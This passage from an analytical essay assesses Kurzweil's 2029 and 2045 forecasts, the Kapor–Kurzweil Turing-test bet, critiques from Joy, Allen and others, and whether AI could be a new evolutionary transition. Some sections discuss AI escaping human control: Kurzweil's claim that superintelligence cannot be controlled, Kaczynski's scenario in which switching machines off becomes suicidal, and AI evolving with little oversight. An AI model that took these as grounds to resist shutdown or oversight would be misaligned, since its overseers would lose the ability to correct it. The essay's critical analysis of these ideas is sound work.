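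Vinge expected software to lag behind hardware because writing it would take many false starts. He therefore thought the first human-level machine would probably run on hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. He also admitted that little was known about the brain's capacity. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match it in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's capacity. Another suspected that single neurons did far more than people supposed and that the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

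A factor of ten billion is 33 doublings, or about fifty years at 18 months each. Vinge thought that in this case the Singularity might never happen. Chips would become too complicated for people to design without better automation, so hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil offered a theory of why the trend should continue. His law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. In the mathematical version he published in 2005, V is the computing power that a given sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

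V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first equation means that better knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and the second means that better computers add to knowledge proportionally faster. Together they give W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time.

Kurzweil then added spending. If the resources that people devote to computing also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and knowledge grows in proportion to N × V, the solution becomes:

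W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃ / c₄) e^(c₄t)]

This is an exponential inside an exponential, so the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Kurzweil thought the historical data showed the same pattern. By his account, computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. He fitted a curve to the century's machines, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

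S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The equations assume that knowledge never becomes harder to find, but they cannot show whether this is true. Good's intelligence explosion needed a similar assumption. If each advance made the next one harder, so that knowledge grew only in proportion to the square root of V, the first pair of equations would give growth proportional to the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth.

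### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

**The brain's capacity.** Kurzweil used three estimates of the computing power needed to reproduce what each region of the brain does, without simulating every neuron. Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, was 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. A model of how people locate sounds needed 10¹¹ for a region with at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which also scales to about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸, which scales to 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. Kurzweil chose 10¹⁶ to be conservative.

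The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all depend on the same assumption. Each starts from a small brain region that does a well-understood job in sensation or movement, and assigns the regions behind language and planning a similar amount of computing power for their size.

In 2005 a personal computer did a little more than 10⁹ calculations per second. Kurzweil's chart showed $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025, and his fitted formula gives 2023. He chose an earlier date, about 2020, because specialised chips could do repetitive work much more cheaply and people could use the idle capacity of computers on the internet.

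Kurzweil said in Edge's *The Singularity* that without software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He expected the software to come from studying the brain. Scanners were improving exponentially, and researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. In 2002 he predicted that within 20 to 25 years people would be able to send scanners the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to record its connections from close up. Engineers would work out the methods each region used and reproduce them in a machine, which would then have to be educated. He expected this to take about a decade longer than the hardware, so he predicted a machine that could pass the Turing test by 2029.

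Kurzweil used "the Singularity" to mean an enormous expansion of human intelligence through merging with machines, and he dated it to 2045 using another calculation about hardware. He assumed that by 2030 the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. In the early 2030s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so a year's spending would add 10²⁶. At 10¹⁶ per brain, that equals ten billion human brains, roughly the whole human race. Kurzweil did not count this as the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's spending would add a billion times the capacity of humanity, which he considered profound enough to qualify.

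The choice of a billion is a matter of judgement, since a thousand times human capacity would also be a profound change and would have given an earlier date. The calculation estimates how much computing people will buy, so it doesn't show whether anyone will know by that year how to turn it into intelligence.

### If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000

Kurzweil also estimates that simulating the details of every neuron would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second (10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal). If a machine needs that much, the estimate of 10¹⁶ is too low by a factor of 1,000.

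The extra factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten more doublings, which moves the hardware date from 2020 to 2030 if computing power per dollar doubles every year. Kurzweil put the delay at about eight years because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. Doubling has since taken longer than a year. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every 16 months.

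| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Delay according to Kurzweil in 2005 | Delay if power doubles yearly | Delay at the rate since 2005 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1 million | 15 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| 1 billion | 21 years | 30 years | 40 years |

Because the method assumes that computing power doubles every 16 months, even a very large error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only about a decade. This tolerance for error is the method's best feature, and it explains why people who disagreed greatly about the brain could still roughly agree on the date. But it applies only to the date for sufficient hardware, because unsolved software problems don't become easier at a similarly steady rate.

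### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Turing left most of the details of his test open, so Kurzweil and Kapor had to settle them. Kurzweil (2002) gives the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three people. Each interview lasts two hours, compared with five minutes in Turing's forecast. The interviews total 24 hours, six of them with the computer. The human candidates must be unknown to the judges and have no machine enhancement, and every candidate may invent a life history. A three-person committee chooses the judges and the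 human candidates. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone to serve instead, and those two members choose the third.

The computer has to pass in two ways. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people. Here is an invented set of rankings:

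| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Person A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Person B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Person C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The computer ties with B and beats C, so it passes this part. The ranking prevents a machine from winning if judges accept it as human but find it distinctly odder than the real people. The rules are much stricter than Turing's 30 per cent, but they still test only conversation, so a machine could win the bet for Kurzweil without being able to do most jobs.

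Kapor (2002), in *Bet 1*, argued that a judge could ask about anything in human experience, and that a computer would have none. People constantly talk about their bodies, their feelings and the physical world around them. Kurzweil planned to educate his machine by having it read, but Kapor thought most human knowledge was tacit. People learn from experience how it feels to lose their balance or embarrass a friend, and they never write most of this knowledge down, so a judge could still identify a machine that had read a whole library. Kapor also doubted that anyone knew enough to treat the brain as a computer. Hormones regulate emotion and emotion affects thought, and researchers understood little of how this worked.

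In his argument, published beside Kapor's, Kurzweil agreed that software was the harder problem, and he expected brain scanning to solve it. He thought the Turing test was a good one because no set of tricks would let a machine pass without human-level intelligence. He wrote that once a machine had basic language skills, it would quickly expand its knowledge by reading all of human literature and millions of websites.

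The two men disagreed about whether text contains enough of human life for a machine to imitate a person. This was the most useful part of the exchange, because language models later provided a test of nearly the same question. They learned from text without having bodies or childhoods, and they can discuss embarrassment and lost balance convincingly. Much knowledge is tacit, as Kapor said, but people have written so much about their experiences that a machine can infer a great deal of what no single book explains. The bet doesn't depend on whether that amounts to understanding, which is Searle's question.

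### Objections and replies

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts from growth curves, argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve, which eventually levels off, for an exponential. The physicist Paul Davies made a similar point in a 2006 review of Kurzweil's book, arguing that exponential growth always reaches some limit. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling a technology has reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the rate is only 1 per cent lower than at the start, so past data may give almost no warning of the slowdown.

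Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argued that computing as a whole had moved from one curve to the next, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. As each approached its limit, researchers had more reason to develop its successor. He expected flat silicon chips to reach their limit by the late 2010s and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over.

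In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess objects to the acceleration itself. He follows Kurzweil's account of progress doubling in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on, and finds that it quickly becomes absurd. If each interval were half the previous one, infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years. Kurzweil's formula avoids that result because a double exponential is finite at every date. Kurzweil preferred this formula partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

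Modis and Davies were right that no exponential growth lasts forever, but Kurzweil needed this one to last only a few more decades. It continued through 2023, mostly on silicon chips that do many calculations in parallel, without nanotubes. His forecast for 2045 depended much more on the doubling time continuing to shrink, which it did not.

The neuroscientist David Linden accepted that data about the brain was growing exponentially, but he thought that understanding of the brain was growing much more slowly. In genetics, for example, sequencing a human genome has become more than 30,000 times cheaper by Kurzweil's own figures, but biologists' understanding of genes has not improved in proportion.

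The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 2006 that Kurzweil had not explained why the software would succeed, which was the argument he most needed. Kurzweil had plenty of graphs of processors and scanners, but none measured progress towards a program that could think. He could point to two dozen brain regions that researchers had already modelled, but these mostly process sound and other sensations, and success on the easier regions does not show how quickly researchers will model the rest. Early AI researchers had made the same mistake when they expected their methods for small problems to work on large ones.

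Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the fullest version of this objection in 2011. They argued that as scientists study a natural system more closely, they keep finding it more complicated than they thought, and each further step requires more specialised knowledge. They called this the complexity brake. Their argument in effect denies the assumption in Kurzweil's equations that each advance makes the next one easier.

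According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software, which could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in science, and that a complete map of its connections would not be enough. In an example repeated in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they pointed out that a programmer could not simulate a bird's flight from a full diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

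In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking, since his article cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil's main substantive reply repeated a point from his argument for the bet. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but most of it is repetition, and he estimated that only 23 million bytes were useful information. He argued that the brain's design has to fit within that amount, so it must be simple enough for people to manage, and that the rest of an adult brain's complexity comes from growth and experience.

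The reply shows that the initial design is short, but a short design can still be very hard to work out. A few lines of code can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them, and the genome depends on a living cell to carry out its instructions. Allen and Greaves had the stronger argument about neuroscience, but their case against the date also required the third route to fail.

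### The derivation in 2026

Kurzweil told Science Friday that the latest machine in his data did 135 billion calculations per second. His chart, which runs to 2023, counts calculations per second per dollar, so $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. That exceeds Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power several years before his deadline. But it is about one seventy-fifth of the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy by 2020, which would still have cost around $74,000. If prices have kept falling at their average rate since 2005, $1,000 buys about 6 × 10¹⁴ in 2026 and will buy 10¹⁶ in about 2031, roughly eleven years later than he expected.

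These figures depend on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card launched at $999 in January 2025, does about 5.6 × 10¹³ calculations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises 1.8 × 10¹⁵ for 4-bit numbers, which are much less precise but often good enough for running a language model.

In the same interview, Kurzweil recalled expecting to need about a trillion calculations per second by 2029 and said the trend was on track. He seems to have meant a trillion per dollar, or 10¹⁵ for $1,000. In 2005 he had specified ten times that capacity by 2020. The trend is on track for the newer target but not for the 2005 one.

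Brain scanning did not supply the software. Nobody is sending scanners through the capillaries of human brains to map the connections between neurons. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has hundreds of thousands of times as many. Language models use artificial neurons loosely inspired by real ones, but engineers did not design the rest by copying regions of a brain.

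The software came mainly from learning on a huge scale. Engineers write a fairly short program for a language model, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers in its network to better predict an enormous collection of text. With enough text and computing power, the network can learn to answer questions, translate and write programs, although nobody wrote separate rules for these tasks. This was Allen and Greaves's third route, and it did not require a detailed understanding of the brain. Kurzweil himself now credits AI's breakthroughs to better algorithms and the arrival of big data.

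Parts of his account fit language models. He expected machines to read everything, but thought they would first need language skills derived from the brain. Language models acquired those skills by reading. His argument about the genome also fits rather well, since the initial program is small and training supplies nearly everything else.

Moravec's forecast of the method was more accurate. In 1998 he observed that programs for recognising print and speech had begun to learn from examples once computers were fast enough. He expected big computers at a factory to process large sets of training data, and the results to be copied to huge numbers of cheaper machines. AI companies now work in much this way. But he also thought that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less, so AI would have to wait for the $1,000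 machine. He overlooked that copying lets a company sell one trained model to millions of customers, so it can afford to spend billions of dollars on training.

Kurzweil's date can still be nearly right, because it depends on when the software arrives, and the software need not arrive by the route he expected. This would not be entirely luck. Learning from data on this scale, which replaced that route, was hopeless until computing became very cheap, and Kurzweil had expected that to happen when many of his critics did not.

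Kurzweil's exact year deserves less credit. He expected $1,000 to buy enough computing power by 2020, and he got 2029 by adding about a decade for brain research. That hardware is running late and the brain research did not produce the software, but companies have spent far more than $1,000 on each system. These errors push the date in opposite directions, much as Moravec's revisions did between 1988 and 1998. Vinge's window and Moravec's deadline add little independent support, because all three men extended the same trend.

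Even if the 2029 forecast proved entirely correct, it would be weak evidence for the 2045 one. Kurzweil kept the 2045 date in his 2024 book, but it requires $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. That is 39 doublings from the 2023 figure, which would take until about 2076 at 16 months each. To get there by 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every seven months, more than twice as fast as it has since 2005.

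## 1999 to 2026: the comparison with genetics, nanotechnology and the advent of biology

Kurzweil ranked strong AI as more important than genetics and nanotechnology, the other revolutions he expected this century, and as important as the origin of life. The second is a much stronger claim, because every century has a most important technology, but life has begun only once as far as anyone knows.

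### Why Kurzweil ranked strong AI first

Nanotechnology as Kurzweil imagined it would let people build almost anything by positioning molecules, but someone would still have to work out what to build and how. He argued that a superhuman machine could solve whatever design problems remained. Strong AI would therefore lead to nanotechnology.

The advantages that Kurzweil expected to take machines past the human level, such as copying what they learn, also support the ranking. One machine could combine the best human skill in transistor design and in musical composition, while few people have time to master both. Evolution made people good at recognising faces and speech but not at finding patterns in financial data, whereas a machine could use the same methods on any kind of pattern. These are his best arguments because they don't depend on superintelligence. AI companies already run huge numbers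 of copies of a single trained model, each able to do whatever the original learned to do.

Kurzweil's argument about control is less convincing. He thought people could at least try to manage nanotechnology, which is powerful but not necessarily intelligent, but that "superintelligence innately cannot be controlled". He reasoned that a more intelligent process will always outcompete a less intelligent one. There are plenty of counter-examples in nature. Bacteria have lived alongside animals with brains for hundreds of millions of years and are in no danger of being outcompeted. Intelligence gives an advantage when rivals want the same things and planning helps to get them. That covers business, politics and war, so the worry about control is serious, but his principle doesn't show that control is impossible.

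Kurzweil expected a delay before all this followed, a period of consolidation in which machines that could pass the Turing test would catch up with trained engineers. This assumes that machines acquire abilities in roughly the order people do, with ordinary competence before expertise. Language models instead became better than most people at programming and mathematics while still failing at some puzzles that a child can solve. A machine might therefore be able to help with AI research before it can match an average person at everything, and the period of consolidation could be short or partly over by the time people agree that strong AI has arrived.

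### Nanotechnology was due first

Kurzweil expected full molecular manufacturing around 2025, a few years before strong AI. He thought nanotechnology would supply cheap hardware for AI and the tiny scanners he wanted to send into the brain, and that AI would help design nanotechnology.

In 2026 nobody can build a general-purpose assembler, a machine that makes products molecule by molecule. Researchers can fold DNA into tiny shapes and simple moving parts, and since 1989 they have been able to position single atoms with a microscope, but they cannot manufacture ordinary goods with either method. Nobody has robots that repair cells from within the bloodstream either, which Kurzweil expected between about 2024 and 2029. The particles that carry some vaccines into the body are nanometres across, but they are droplets of fat without machinery.

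Genetic medicine has done better. Kurzweil expected doctors to switch off harmful genes with RNA interference, and in 2018 American regulators approved the first drug that works this way. In 2023 British regulators approved the first medicine based on CRISPR gene editing, a treatment for two inherited blood disorders. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editing therapy designed for his own mutation. But Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that within ten to twenty years biotechnology would provide the means to stop, and in many cases reverse, disease and ageing. Most gene therapies so far are very expensive and treat rare conditions, and none has stopped ageing.

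Strong AI has one fewer rival because nobody has built an assembler, but a working assembler might have mattered more than the AI of 2026. The order of events is better evidence for Kurzweil's ranking. AI advanced without help from nanotechnology, and it has begun to help the other sciences. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts protein structures. This gives some support to the idea that intelligence speeds up everything else, although curing a disease takes much more than predicting a structure.

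### Joy's case for giving some research up

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, said his anxiety began the day he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Joy was sitting with Searle, who told Kurzweil that people would not turn into robots because robots could not be conscious. Joy then read a draft of Kurzweil's next book and felt sure that it understated the dangers.

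Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, accepted that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be immensely powerful. He worried most that their products could copy themselves, so that one engineered germ or tiny robot could become billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also warned that a small group might be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large, well-guarded facilities that nuclear weapons had required. He expected molecular assemblers within about twenty years and thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030.

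Joy also quoted Moravec on how superior machines might displace people without malice. Moravec noted that when North and South America joined, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could prevent this for a long time by taxing the robots' output.

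If self-replication is the main danger, as Joy thought, then intelligence is not what makes a technology important, since a virus can spread without it. Genetic engineering might come first on this measure, because it is the only one of the three technologies that starts with things that already copy themselves in the wild. Joy and Kurzweil agreed about how powerful the technologies were, but Joy's argument is not a reason to single out strong AI.

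Joy considered building defences but rejected the idea. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a planetary immune system of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy pointed out that it might malfunction and attack living things. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the international ban that followed in 1972. These weapons were very hard to develop but would have been easy for others to copy.

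That precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. Countries also gave up little of commercial value when they renounced these weapons, but Joy admitted that companies were developing the new technologies for profit. He also admitted that inspectors would have trouble telling forbidden work from permitted work. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply published the same year, called his proposal unrealistic.

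### Brown and Duguid's reply

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, argued that Joy had ignored how people respond to new technology. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts promised a small nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. Protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened local residents then greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified food had also looked unstoppable until consumers began to boycott it and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

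They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", that is, of treating every step after the first few as trivial. Joy had gone from the discovery of a small protein fragment that could copy itself to the prospect of a robot species, with very little in between.

Brown and Duguid were right that useful nanotechnology systems were probably decades away. Their reason was that nobody had a detailed route from simulation to a practical system, although Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle had already designed molecular devices and simulated them successfully at Xerox's research centre. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who expected a superhuman designer to clear the way for nanotechnology, because designs were already ahead of what anyone could make. A better designer might find the missing route, but it would probably have to run many experiments, which take time however fast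 it thinks.

They were badly wrong about AI. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer scientists were about as far as ever from building a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old, but language models have since learned those skills.

The evidence since 2000 on their main point, that society shapes technology, is mixed. Joy thought golden rice, genetically modified to supply vitamin A, was probably a good thing. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. Modified soybeans, however, were already common in 2000 and now make up roughly three-quarters of the world's crop. Farmers found them profitable, and shoppers seldom see them because most become oil or animal feed. AI resembles the soybeans more than the rice, since businesses have strong reasons to adopt it whatever the public thinks.

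Brown and Duguid added that warnings can prevent the disasters they describe, and they thought the warnings of Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had done so. This makes Joy's warnings hard to judge, because the absence of a catastrophe might mean either that he was wrong or that people were careful. Nanotechnology is easier to judge because it never advanced far enough for caution to make much difference.

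### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil took the comparison with biology from his history of the universe, which he divided into six epochs according to how patterns of information exist and develop.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of connections between neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
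| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Technology that has absorbed the methods of biology |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

Each epoch uses the products of the one before it. Chemistry made DNA possible, DNA built brains, and brains invented technology. In the last epoch, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter on a cosmic scale.

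Strong AI has no row of its own. Kurzweil dated the fifth epoch from the Singularity, so a machine that passed the Turing test in 2029 would appear late in the fourth. In his scheme, the event comparable to the start of biology is the merger he expected in the 2040s, and strong AI is a step towards it. He also chose the epochs himself, and a list that leads from atoms to computers in four stages was likely to put computers near the top. A list made for another purpose would be a fairer test.

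### The biologists' criteria

The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up such a list in 1995. To explain how living things became more complex, they identified eight major transitions in evolution, including the joining of separate genes into chromosomes and the origins of complex cells, animals and plants, and human language. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that they mainly defined a transition as a change in how "information is stored and transmitted". They also noted that after many of the transitions, things that had reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply energy in complex cells, descend from free-living bacteria but now multiply only inside those cells.

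Language meets the test about information but not the test about reproduction, because people who use it still have their own children. Critics therefore complained that the list mixed different kinds of events. Many biologists now focus on the formation of new units that natural selection can act on.

A major transition is also a smaller event than the advent of biology. All eight happened after molecules had begun to copy themselves, which natural selection requires. If AI were the ninth, it would be comparable to the origin of animals or of language. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought that the transitions they described could easily not have happened and that no more need follow.

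### Do AI systems meet them?

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, concluded that a new major transition was already under way. Much of their case rests on the quantity of digital information. In 2014 the world stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes, some 500 times as much as it would take to record the genome of every living person. The DNA in all the cells on Earth would come to about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes, and they estimated that digital storage could match this in about 110 years if it grew by 38 per cent a year, the top of their range. If storage doubles every 2.5 years, the average they give for the previous three decades, it would take 51 doublings, or about 128 years.

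These totals are weak evidence about evolution. The DNA figure counts the same genome again in each of the trillions of cells in a human body, and a hard drive full of holiday videos holds a lot of data that is not evolving. The comparison has to be based on what happens to the information, starting with how it is copied.

Digital copying is far more accurate than biological copying. Gillings and colleagues give error rates of about one in 10,000 to one in a million for RNA and one in 100 million to one in 10 billion for DNA, while the rate for computers can be as low as about one in 10¹⁷. But a trained model does not normally copy itself, and engineers copy it because it is useful or customers will pay for it. This need not rule out the comparison with biology, since a virus can't copy itself either and needs a cell's machinery to do it.

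Inheritance is less straightforward. Developers often make a new model by training an old one further, so the new model starts with everything the old one learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals passed on traits they had acquired during their lives. Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that present AI systems show "persistence without descent", meaning that they accumulate changes, as a city does, but do not have offspring. This description fits a service that one company keeps updating. It fits models that anyone can download less well, because thousands of people make their own modified versions and others modify those in turn, which produces something very like a family tree.

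Digital copying is so accurate that it produces almost no random mutations. Variation comes instead from people retraining models, combining parts of different ones and trying new designs. Because these changes are mostly deliberate, digital evolution could be much faster than biological evolution. People also usually decide which variants survive.

In April 2026, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary announced that Szathmáry and two colleagues expected AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution to emerge soon. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" scenario. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the ecosystem scenario as one in which variants compete with little oversight and those that spread best win. The breeder scenario resembles the way people turned wolves into dogs without losing control of them.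 Antibiotic resistance is closer to the ecosystem scenario, because it evolved in bacteria without anyone selecting for it on purpose.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought they had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. That is a sensible argument for taking precautions, but it does not answer Boudry's objection about the current situation, on which he seems to be right. Most attempts to make AI systems evolve still take place in isolated test environments under human supervision, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

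AI systems also depend on people for electricity, chips, data centres and repairs. Gillings and colleagues reply that animals can't reproduce without energy either, but wild animals find their own food. Modern maize is a better comparison, because it can hardly reproduce unless farmers plant it, yet it has evolved a great deal under their care. Dependence on people therefore doesn't rule out evolution, though it does let people stop AI systems from evolving if they are willing to do without them.

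### Could people and AI become one unit?

A new unit of selection might also combine people with AI. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that rules imposed from outside can turn a loose association into such a unit, and reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell that shows how.

Researchers mixed two strains of one bacterium, identical except that one glowed red and the other green, in 60 small wells. An equal mixture looks yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 mixtures closest to yellow and used each to start two new ones, so that each mixture reproduced as a unit. In a control group they chose the 30 at random. Green cells grow slightly faster, and after 35 rounds they had taken over every mixture in the control group. The mixtures selected for yellow still contained both strains, although the strains did nothing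 for each other at the start.

Rainey imagines a society that gives every child an AI system copied from the ones the parents used. Families would then pass on combinations of genes and software, and if some combinations had more children than others, natural selection would act on the combination. He thinks a society could set this up soon, and that it might even happen unintentionally.

It could start soon but would not get far this century, because 35 rounds at about 28 years per human generation would take nearly a thousand years. AI companies also replace their models so often that a system copied from a child's parents would be obsolete before the child started school, though the information it held about the family could move to a newer one. Rainey's 2026 paper suggests a faster route through businesses. If a firm stored its routines, training and decision-making in an AI system, somebody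 could found a similar firm by copying that system. Competition would then favour the combinations of staff and software that left the most descendants.

Rainey also developed these ideas with Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of their joint paper, describes an arrangement in which people supply energy and reproduction while AI handles information. Hochberg says there that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of life. In a gloomier later paper, Rainey warns that people could end up like the bacteria that became mitochondria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Both may be right, since a stable arrangement can still be bad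 for some of its parts.

Other researchers distrust such comparisons. *Darwin in the machine* (2025) argues that stories about machines evolving affect how people treat them, and calls for caution about classing AI with living things. The criteria are at least specific, and by them AI's development so far looks more like domestication than the arrival of a new form of life.

### What "comparable in importance" could mean

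If Kurzweil meant that strong AI would be a new kind of evolving thing, AI systems would have to make copies that nobody had chosen to make, the copies would have to differ in ways they passed on, and those that spread better would have to become more common over many generations. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for regulators to turn conditions like these into measurable limits. Nobody has shown that any AI system meets all of these conditions outside a controlled setting. But this reading has little to do with intelligence, since a simple program might evolve on its own and a brilliant machine might never reproduce. Strong AI could therefore arrive on time without being comparable to biology in this sense.

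He might instead have meant that something other than people would shape the planet. Life did this when microbes filled the air with oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago, more than a billion years after life began. People have done it much faster, and by one estimate the things they have made now weigh about as much as all living things. By other measures, technology is still minor. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* estimates that living things transmit about a billion times as much information per second as technology does.

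The evidence for this reading would be AI systems deciding how to use land, energy and materials in ways that people could not overrule. Dependence alone is not enough, since Kurzweil already wrote in 2005 that the economy would grind to a halt if every AI system stopped. Joy quotes a passage on how dependence might turn into loss of control, which he first read in Kurzweil's book without knowing that the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski had written it. In the passage, people let machines make more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions become too complex for anyone to take back and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". A practical test is whether governments and companies can still shut down or replace the systems they rely on, and how difficult that would be. In 2026 they can still replace any particular model, though doing without AI would be much harder.

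The phrase could also be a figure of speech for "extremely important". Supporting that claim would require evidence that AI changes people's lives more than electricity, antibiotics or nuclear weapons did, rather than evidence from biology. Kurzweil probably meant more than that, because he built a history of the universe around the comparison and called intelligence the most powerful force in the universe.

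## 2007 to 2025: how past forecasts fared and what researchers expected

By 2012 people had published enough predictions of when human-level AI would arrive that researchers could study them as a group. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. The database held 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

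### Always twenty years away

The 95 forecasts came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 thus became 2017, which was 24 years away when he wrote. If a forecaster named the year by which the chance reached 50 per cent, Armstrong used that year. A few forecasts were for AI slightly below or above human level, and he left those dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common. Some statements required judgement. "Within thirty years" could be a range, which puts the date fifteen years away, or a deadline, which puts it thirty years away.

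Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the forecasts as expert, meaning they came from people in AI, software or a related field. The other 33 came mostly from journalists, writers and amateurs. Twenty-one of the expert forecasts (34 per cent) and 13 of the others (39 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

One cynical explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes a forecaster's work seem important but is too distant for anyone to be embarrassed if the forecast is wrong. Another is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age, an idea that Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. The data did not support the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan in 55 cases, and only 12 of those forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's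 expected death.

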